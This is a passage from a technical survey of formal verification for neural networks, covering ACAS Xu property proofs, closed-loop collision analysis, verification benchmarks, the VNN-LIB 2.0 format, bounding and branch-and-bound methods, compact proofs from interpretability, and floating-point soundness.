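| 3, 4 | With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each |
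| 5 | With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| 6, 9, 10 | The advice is consistent within a given region | Proved for 1 network each |
| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Violated |

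The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the counterexample to property 8, a network's output differed from the table, so the network needed retraining. The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. That property was too strict, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

The proved properties are narrow. Property 3, for example, covers about one part in 40 million of each network's operating range. In the cases it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the right advisory comes too late to help.

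### From single decisions to collisions

Users want the aircraft not to collide, which depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. A proof about this closed loop needs a model of the aircraft as well as the network. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed. They defined a near collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

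Bak and Tran first rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The networks then receive only a finite number of inputs, so one can run them on each input instead of reasoning about their weights. Starting from every possible near collision, Bak and Tran worked backwards one second at a time and kept only the earlier states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the later state. If no chain of states reaches back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, and so out of range of each other, the rounded system is safe.

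The search found such chains within a minute. The encounters also ended in near collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding. In one, a slow ownship begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into danger. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

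Random simulation would have found few of these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07.

The properties that Katz and colleagues proved cannot imply collision avoidance, because they hold for networks that cause near collisions. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but their proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two fast aircraft can close by 2,400 feet in that time, enough to pass through the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

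### Controllers over time

Other closed-loop specifications limit both the starting states and the duration. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe twelve such problems from a friendly competition between verification tools. In one, a car with a neural cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy

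$$\text{gap} \geq 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the following car's speed. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 52 metres. The theorem covers only starts with $v$ between 30 and 30.2 and a gap between 79 and 100 metres. Another problem requires a small vehicle to reach a target region within ten seconds. This rules out a controller that stays safe by never moving.

A stability proof has no time limit. It uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. If $F(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under the controller, the main condition is

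$$V(F(x)) < V(x).$$

For a system that halves its state at every step, $V(x) = x^2$ works, because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. If the condition holds throughout a region around the resting state, the system can't leave that region and moves towards rest. The contest's LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a flying robot with four rotors, whose controller and $V$ are both produced by training. In each problem, the verifier has to prove the condition on a ring of states $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. A small neural network is also trained to approximate the equations of the robot's physics, so that the verifier only has to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the real robot only to the extent that this approximation holds.

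Cersyve, another contest benchmark, uses an invariant, like the proofs for dividers. A trained network called a safety certificate marks a set $S$ of states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

1. Every state in $S$ satisfies the safety constraint.
2. From every state in $S$, the controller leads to another state in $S$.

Together these keep the system safe for as long as it runs, if it starts in $S$ and the model of its motion is right. The benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each proof covers the whole bounded state space. But $S$ may be small, and the theorem doesn't cover a system that starts outside it.

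### Ranges and monotonicity

Some properties describe how an output should depend on an input. Collins Aerospace proposed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. One type of property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Another type, monotonicity, requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 percent from a given point. An engineer can justify both without knowing a particular component's true remaining life, which usually nobody knows until the component fails. But neither requires the estimate to be close to that true value.

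The contest's NN4Sys benchmark includes a learned index, which is a network that predicts where a database stores a record. The database contains the correct position of every record, so the specification can bound the prediction error across whole intervals of inputs. In this respect, a learned index is more like an adder than an image classifier. However, a learned index normally consists of several small networks, and the first selects which one runs next. The verifiers couldn't handle this selection, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original design.

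### Inputs that another model defines

A box of pixel values is a poor description of the changes that occur in practice. Tilting a handwritten digit, for instance, changes many pixels a lot, but in a coordinated way. One remedy is to describe the changes with a generative model $G$, a network that turns a few numbers $z$ into an image. The property becomes

$$\text{for every } z \in Z, \quad \text{class}(G(x, z)) = \text{the correct label of } x.$$

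The contest's distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator $G$ to specify slanted digits. $G$ takes a fixed image and a description $z$ of the slant, where $z$ can be anywhere in a small region $Z$ around a typical slant. The theorem covers every image that $G$ can produce this way. If $G$ draws slanted digits badly, the theorem applies to those bad drawings rather than to real slanted digits.

A second benchmark, cGAN, combines two networks. The first is meant to generate an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a specified distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to match the specified distance. It therefore still holds if the specified distance is 10 metres, the first network draws the vehicle at 20, and the second wrongly estimates 10.

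For text, the contest's safeNLP benchmark specifies boxes in a space of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. One of its two small classifiers detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the proposers produced variants by changing letters, replacing words or rephrasing, and computed an embedding of 30 numbers for each variant. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

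The theorem is about points in the box, and how those points relate to sentences depends on the embedding. A new paraphrase can land outside the box, where the theorem doesn't apply. The box can also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the property requires the network to give a wrong answer. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful objects and vectors the embedding gap. It arises even for simple data. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", verifiers usually allow the whole interval between them, including meaningless values such as 0.97.

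### VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read their specifications in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, a file declares the inputs as X0, X1 and so on and the outputs as Y0, Y1 and so on, and lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. The network is in a separate ONNX file. A robustness property for one image of a digit can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

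*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four shortcomings of version 1.0. It has no formal syntax, and tools have implemented incompatible variants. It can describe only one network, with one input and one output array. It has no number types, so a file can't specify whether a proof should use exact real numbers or floating-point numbers. It also has no formal semantics to define the problem a file describes.

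In two benchmarks, contest participants worked around these limits by changing the network, so the verifier analyses a different network from the one in use. The LinearizeNN benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. Its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output, so that the specification could refer to both. The other benchmark checks whether a network's plans for a power grid obey physical laws that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no such functions, so the proposers built the laws into the network.

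Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list on 14 December 2025. It allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on values inside a network. The following lines look for a counterexample to the claim that a network never decreases:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
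  (declare-input C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The verifier searches for inputs A and C, with A no larger than C, for which the network's output is larger for A than for C. Since the file declares `g` as a copy of `f`, the verifier can reuse results about one for the other.

Version 2.0 also requires users to state which number type they are using. Many verifiers treat networks as functions of exact real numbers, although the networks run in floating point. A user who writes `real` instead of `float32` explicitly accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

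Roy and colleagues checked the new definitions in the theorem prover Agda, but the meaning of a query also depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence. A working group has been developing a precise definition for part of ONNX since 2024 and has not announced a release date. The new version also keeps the arithmetic operations of the old one, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its sines and cosines inside the network.

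Cordeiro and colleagues regard the lack of good languages for specifications and programs as a main obstacle to neural network verification. Users have to negate each property by hand, and discrepancies have appeared between the property that guides a network's training and the one that a verifier later checks. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write a property once, apply it to a whole dataset and generate the low-level queries automatically. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda for use in a proof about a larger program. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a proof into three steps:

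1. The network has a certain property of vectors.
2. Any network with that property behaves correctly on the real objects that the vectors represent.
3. Any component that behaves in this way makes the whole program correct.

The ten ACAS Xu properties belong to the first step. With a richer language, engineers could state the other two and see that nobody had proved them. The language would not have made the networks safe, and it can't supply a missing definition. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical description, so specifications cover small regions around the training examples instead.

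## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A verifier computes bounds on a network's output from bounds on its input. If the output bounds are too loose to settle the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow exponentially, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Hardware verification is just as hard in the worst case, but engineers can break a hardware proof into lemmas about intermediate values whose meaning they know. A trained network comes without such lemmas. Automatically generated lemmas have helped prove local robustness for a network with about a million neurons, but lemmas found by reverse engineering have so far covered only toy models.

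### A network with two ReLUs

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods differ:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+0.5) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 1.$$

The claim to prove, $f(x) \leq 1$, is true because $f$ is 0 up to $x=-0.5$, rises linearly to 1 at $x=0.5$, and stays at 1 after that. Any upper bound above 1 therefore comes from imprecision in the method. Let $z_1 = x+0.5$ and $z_2 = x-0.5$ be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their outputs.

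Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range:

1. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, $z_1$ lies in $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $z_2$ in $[-1.5, 0.5]$.
2. A ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so $a_1$ lies in $[0, 1.5]$ and $a_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$.
3. The largest possible value of $a_1 - a_2$ is then $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$.

This does not prove the claim, because the bound combines $a_1 = 1.5$, which requires $x = 1$, with $a_2 = 0$, which requires $x \leq 0.5$. The ranges leave out the fact that both values depend on the same $x$.

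Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece from $c$ to $d$ above 0.5, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on $f$ of $(d+0.5)-(c-0.5) = 1 + (d-c)$. Fifty pieces of width 0.01 are therefore enough to prove $f \leq 1.01$ there, but no finite number of pieces is enough to prove $f \leq 1$.

The triangle relaxation keeps $x$ as a variable and replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then $a = \text{ReLU}(z)$ satisfies

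$$a \geq 0, \qquad a \geq z, \qquad a \leq \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph of $a$ against $z$, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. For the first ReLU, $l=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$, so

$$a_1 \leq \frac{1.5\,(z_1+0.5)}{2} = 0.75\,(x+1).$$

An upper bound on $f$ also needs a lower bound on $a_2$, which is the larger of 0 and $x-0.5$. Together these give

$$f(x) \leq 0.75\,(x+1) - \max(0,\, x-0.5).$$

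The right-hand side has slope 0.75 up to $x=0.5$ and slope −0.25 after it, so its maximum is 1.125, at $x=0.5$. For a larger network, the maximum is found with a linear programming (LP) solver, which optimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

The remaining gap disappears if one treats the two possible signs of $x+0.5$ separately:

- If $x+0.5 \leq 0$, then $a_1 = 0$. Since $a_2 \geq 0$, $f \leq 0$.
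- If $x+0.5 \geq 0$, then $a_1 = x+0.5$. Since $a_2 \geq x-0.5$, $f \leq (x+0.5)-(x-0.5) = 1$.

The cases cover every $x$, so the claim holds. The second ReLU needs no split, because $a_2 \geq x-0.5$ whatever the sign of $x-0.5$. Splitting would not have helped interval arithmetic, which still gives a bound of 1.5 when $x+0.5 \geq 0$.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Solving a linear program for each bound is slow in a large network, so verifiers mostly use cheaper approximations. One of them is the zonotope, which writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here $x$ is one such unknown, and each ReLU adds another, $e_1$ or $e_2$, for its approximation error:

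$$a_1 = 0.5625 + 0.75x + 0.1875e_1, \qquad a_2 = 0.0625 + 0.25x + 0.1875e_2.$$

Subtracting gives $f = 0.5 + 0.5x + 0.1875e_1 - 0.1875e_2$, which is at most 1.375. This bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic because some of the dependence on $x$ cancels. It is looser than the one from the triangle because a zonotope encloses each ReLU in a parallelogram, which allows negative outputs. Kaulen and colleagues list two contest tools built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT.

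DeepPoly and CROWN use linear bound propagation instead. They keep one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each ReLU, and substitute these backwards from the output until only the network's inputs remain. The upper bound for $a_1$ is again $0.75(x+1)$. For the lower bound, any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, since $a_2 \geq \alpha z_2$ whether $z_2$ is positive or negative. The result is

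$$f(x) \leq 0.75(x+1) - \alpha(x-0.5) = (0.75-\alpha)\,x + 0.75 + 0.5\alpha.$$

A common rule sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. Here that gives $\alpha = 0$ and a bound of 1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 0.75$, $x$ cancels and the bound is 1.125, the same as the linear program's. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them in small steps, as training does with weights. This runs well on GPUs, and stopping early is safe because every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

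### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, which combines these optimised bounds with splitting, won the yearly verification contest in 2025. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It first bounds the whole problem. If the bound doesn't settle the property, it picks a ReLU whose sign is still uncertain, creates one case for each sign, and bounds both. It drops every case that the bounds settle and splits the others again.

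The β is a multiplier that brings the condition for a split into the bound. It has no effect on the upper bound above, but it matters for a lower bound on $f$. In the case $x+0.5 \geq 0$, the relaxation gives

$$f(x) \geq (x+0.5) - 0.25(x+1) = 0.75x + 0.25.$$

Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this only shows that $f \geq -0.5$. But since $x+0.5$ is not negative in this case, the verifier can subtract $\beta(x+0.5)$ for any $\beta \geq 0$ and still have a valid lower bound. Setting $\beta = 0.75$ cancels $x$ and raises the bound to −0.125, so the verifier has used the condition without solving a linear program.

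A verifier can split the input range instead of the ReLUs. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but not networks that take images with thousands of pixels. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

Bounds that treat each ReLU separately lose information however well one chooses their slopes, so some methods add constraints that link several ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) belongs to this line of work. In the example, the joint constraint $a_1 - a_2 \leq 1$ would prove the claim without any split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives extra constraints from cases that the search has already settled. If no counterexample has ReLU 3 active and ReLU 7 inactive, for instance, one inequality can exclude that combination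 from the rest of the search. (A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its output is 0.)

The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN can also shrink a case by removing parts where it has ruled out counterexamples. According to its developers, this can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controller is stable.

### Mixed-integer programming

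A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. With one such variable per ReLU, it can describe a network exactly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that amounts to

$$z = a - s, \quad a \geq 0, \quad s \geq 0, \quad a \leq u(1-\delta), \quad s \leq -l\,\delta, \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, then $s = 0$ and $a = z$, so the ReLU is active. If $\delta = 1$, then $a = 0$ and the ReLU is inactive. The encoding needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU, and these limits exist if every network input has a bounded range.

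Solvers for these programs usually begin by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then describe the triangle again, so in the example the solver starts from 1.125 and then splits on $\delta$. General-purpose solvers have excellent search methods, but they solve a linear program for every case.

*Reluplex* tested one of them, Gurobi, in 2017 on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, only the five that timed out needed splits. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, but it first computes tight limits for each ReLU to make the triangles smaller.

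### Search in the style of SMT solvers

The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It has separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. Suppose it looks for a counterexample with $f = 1.1$ in the network above. One possible run starts with $a_1 = 1.1$ and $a_2 = 0$:

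1. For the first ReLU to output 1.1, $x$ has to be 0.6.
2. At $x=0.6$, the second ReLU outputs 0.1, so $a_1$ has to rise to 1.2 to keep $f$ at 1.1.
3. This requires $x = 0.7$, at which the second ReLU outputs 0.2, and so on.

After five repairs of the first ReLU, $x$ has reached 1, the end of its range. The 2017 implementation splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases after five repairs. If the first ReLU is inactive, $f$ cannot be positive. If it is active, a split on the second gives $f = 1$ in one case and $f \leq 1$ in the other, so no counterexample exists. On other problems, the repairs lead to a solution without any split. Reluplex solved each of the eight queries above in at most 93 seconds.

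The search can also learn from contradictions. If Reluplex has made eight nested choices and reaches a contradiction that already followed from the first five, it can undo the last three at once. NeuralSAT uses a stronger technique from SAT solvers. It records the combination of choices that caused a contradiction so that the search never tries it again. *PICID* (2025) also works on this kind of learning, guided by proofs.

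Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps the SMT approach. Simplex steps can be slow on large networks, where a search may need millions of them. NeuralSAT therefore uses approximate bounds to rule out cases.

| Method | Best upper bound on $f$ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.5 | Loses all relations between values |
| Linear bounds, fixed slopes | 1.5 | Depends heavily on the choice of slope |
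| Zonotope | 1.375 | Encloses each ReLU loosely |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | 1.125 | Repeats the calculation many times |
| Triangle relaxation with an LP solver | 1.125 | Slow on large networks |
| Branch and bound, mixed-integer programming, SMT-style search | 1 | Can take exponential time |

### Why the worst case is hard

A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every problem in NP can be translated quickly into it. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

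One such problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". To show that network verification is at least as hard, one turns each clause into a small piece of network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$" becomes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (p + (1-q) + r)\big).$$

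If at least one part of the clause is true, the inner sum is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0, and $y = 1$. If all three are false ($p=0$, $q=1$, $r=0$), the sum is 0 and $y=0$. The network adds up the outputs for all $n$ clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can reach $n$. The total can reach $n$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a verifier that was always fast could solve 3-SAT quickly.

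The inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1, because a precondition made of linear inequalities would allow every number in between. To exclude those numbers, *Reluplex* adds a check to each input that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

for a small $\varepsilon$ and requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The check fails to do this. At $x = 0.5$ both terms are 0, which the requirement permits. If every variable is 0.5, each clause has an inner sum of 1.5 and outputs 1, so the total is $n$ even for a formula that nobody can satisfy.

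Sälzer and Lange point out that the original proof has a flaw of this kind, which a follow-up paper by the Reluplex team repaired, and give a repair of their own. One condition that works is

$$\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12.$$

The left-hand side is the distance from $x$ to $\tfrac12$, so 0 and 1 are the only values in $[0, 1]$ that satisfy the condition.

Sälzer and Lange also fill a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. The original argument was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but the counterexample's inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. Each ReLU then becomes a linear equation, leaving a linear program solvable in polynomial time. Verification remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

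These results are about the worst case over all networks, including those built to encode a logic puzzle. Trained networks can be much easier to verify. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow $2^{300}$ combinations of signs, about $10^{90}$, but Reluplex proved property 3, which rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, with an average of 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. In the Reluplex experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the signs of all the others. However, the theory does not imply that trained networks are easy to verify, and Reluplex ran out of time on property 7 for a network of the same size.

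Engineers prove multipliers correct even though deciding whether two memoryless circuits ever give different outputs is also NP-complete. NP-completeness therefore doesn't explain why hardware verification has been more successful than neural network verification.

### Proofs with and without lemmas

Engineers split the proof into parts at intermediate values they understand. The division proof, for example, relies on the designer's rule that limits the remainder relative to the divisor, so they don't have to reason about the whole circuit at once.

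The two-ReLU network has a lemma like this. The inputs to its ReLUs always differ by exactly 1, and a ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so $a_1 - a_2 \leq 1$. This proof needs no case analysis. The lemma is easy to find because a person designed the network to limit $x+0.5$ to the range from 0 to 1. Training produces weights without this kind of explanation.

This explains much but not all of the difference between the two fields. Zhao's solver proved binary32 addition correct for every pair of inputs without a lemma from a designer, and network verifiers have proved many properties the same way. The lack of lemmas matters most when a problem becomes too large for the automatic tools. A hardware engineer can then look for a better place to split the proof, while the user of a network verifier has far fewer options.

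### Cutting a network automatically

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, generate the missing lemmas automatically. Their program, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive parts and runs an existing verifier on each. For two parts $N_1$ and $N_2$, the reasoning is:

1. Every input that satisfies the precondition leads $N_1$ to values in a set $I$.
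2. Every value in $I$ leads $N_2$ to an output that satisfies the postcondition.
3. Therefore the whole network has the property.

The set $I$ is a box, with one range for each value at the cut. CoVeNN first computes a box that certainly contains every possible value. It then searches for the most extreme values it can actually produce. It proposes a box between the first box and the range of values found, and tries to prove that this box also contains every possible value. If the proof fails, the verifier's bounds show how far to widen the box.

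In an example from the paper, the safe ranges for two values are −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which are too wide to prove the property. The values found by searching lie within −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. CoVeNN proposes −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, fails to prove these, and widens them to −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. It can prove the property with those ranges.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks that classify or reconstruct images, with 20 randomly generated robustness properties for each network.

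| Verifier | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without improving the boxes | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

The largest network has 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN cut it into three parts and proved 13 of the 20 properties, while neither tool proved any on its own. Much of the gain comes from using less memory, since the standalone tools often needed more than the GPU's 24 gigabytes. Improving the boxes helped a lot on other networks but did not change the number of properties proved on this one. Duong and colleagues did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would for a contest, so the comparison may understate what α,β-CROWN can do.

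A box is a weak lemma, however, because it bounds each value separately. If we cut the two-ReLU network just after its ReLUs, the tightest correct box is $[0, 1.5]$ for $a_1$ and $[0, 0.5]$ for $a_2$. This box contains the impossible pair $(1.5, 0)$, so the best bound any box can give is again 1.5. The lemma $a_1 - a_2 \leq 1$ is useful because it relates the two values, just as the division rule relates the remainder to the divisor.

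Other researchers split the proof at the network's inputs and outputs, where people already know what the numbers mean. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) treats the network as one component of a larger system and identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) works backwards from the safety of the whole system to a specification for the network, using the Vehicle language to connect network verifiers with theorem provers. Splitting the proof this way simplifies the part about the system, but the verifier still has to handle the whole network at once.

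In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues train an extra component on layers close to the output of a network that processes camera images. The component learns to recognise a property of the image that would be hard to specify in pixels. A proof can then refer to that property, but the proof's relevance to real images depends on how well the component recognises it.

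### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to recover a network's lemmas through mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained weights to find the algorithm they carry out. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differ only in the random seed used for training, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent.

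Each model has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to every input number and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. The models learned a simple algorithm in which increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average and the head copies it to the output.

The theorems set a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any model of this design. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

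The longest proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs use the model's algorithm. The rows of the 64-by-64 table of attention scores are nearly identical, because the scores depend almost entirely on which number receives the attention. One can therefore replace the table with a simple approximation and assume the worst about the remaining error.

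| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Use the weighted average | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path around the attention head | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof in the table is shorter by another factor of 16, but its guarantee drops by a further 25 points. Part of that loss has the same cause as the loss in interval arithmetic. Minimising each term of a sum $g(x,y) + h(y,z)$ separately takes little computation, but the two minima may use different values of $y$, which can make the lower bound too low. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the part of $h$ that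 depends mainly on $y$ into the first term. Without this step, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9 percent instead of 70.2.

Across the 102 proof strategies compared, proofs that used more knowledge of the algorithm tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that followed the supposed algorithm more closely. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore be used to test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose.

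The models in this study have no ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer that has a layer of 512 ReLUs and adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The transformer represents numbers as angles on a circle. Averaging the positions of $a$ and $b$ gives half the angle of their sum, and the ReLU layer has to double it. Earlier researchers had run every input and established that the layer doubles the angle, but they had not explained how.

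Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, one for each ReLU:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $k$ is a frequency that the network uses, and $c$ is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59. Comparing the rectangles with the integral gives a bound on the layer's error, and takes far less work than trying every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers. They consider a bound useful if it shows that the error is smaller than the integral. Passing this test supports their explanation but does not by itself prove that the network adds correctly.

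### Errors that add up

Both studies show that a proof about a trained network can use lemmas, but that these lemmas hold only approximately. The identity behind a multiplier's adder tree is exact, so a proof can apply it at every level without introducing error. A trained component deviates slightly from its algorithm, so a proof has to allow for the worst way these deviations could combine.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a network with one layer. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices of learned weights, and a simple approximation of the table is very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the worst-case error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small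 in practice, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks. As one remedy, they suggest estimating how the errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, but the result would no longer be a proof.

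## Does a proof about a network hold for the network as it runs?

A proof about a network does not automatically hold for the network as it runs, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds nearly every operation. The order of its operations also depends on the software library, the chip and the number of inputs it processes together. These differences have a tiny effect on ordinary networks in binary32, and a search through three sets of test images found no robustness proof that rounding invalidated. But a verifier that ignores rounding would return the same result for a network in which the effect is large. Engineers can make the proof apply to the deployed network by adding a bound on the rounding error, using integer arithmetic, or fixing the order of operations.

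### Sound for which network?

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No soundness in the real world*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can return. A verifier can keep its bounds theoretically sound despite its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues show that the deployed network's output can still lie outside those bounds.

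For example, suppose a network adds $2^{24}$, a thousand 1s and $-2^{24}$ in binary32. The exact sum is 1,000. A verifier that adds the 1s first never has to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1,000. A deployed network that adds from left to right loses every 1 to rounding, as in the three-number example at the start, and returns 0. This result lies outside the verifier's interval, even though the interval is correct for exact arithmetic.

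The problem disappears if the verifier adds in the same order as the network. At each step the lower limit rounds down and stays at $2^{24}$, while the upper limit rounds up by 2. After the final subtraction the interval is $[0, 2000]$, which contains both the exact sum and the machine's result. This works for any sum in a known order, because the machine's rounded result always lies between the rounded-down and rounded-up results, and larger operands never give a smaller rounded sum. If the machine's result is between the limits at one step, it is therefore between them at the next.

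A verifier that doesn't know the order can't simply try them all. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers in pairs, even if $a+b$ and $b+a$ count as the same. A cruder bound covers every order at once. For $n$ numbers $a_i$, the error is at most about

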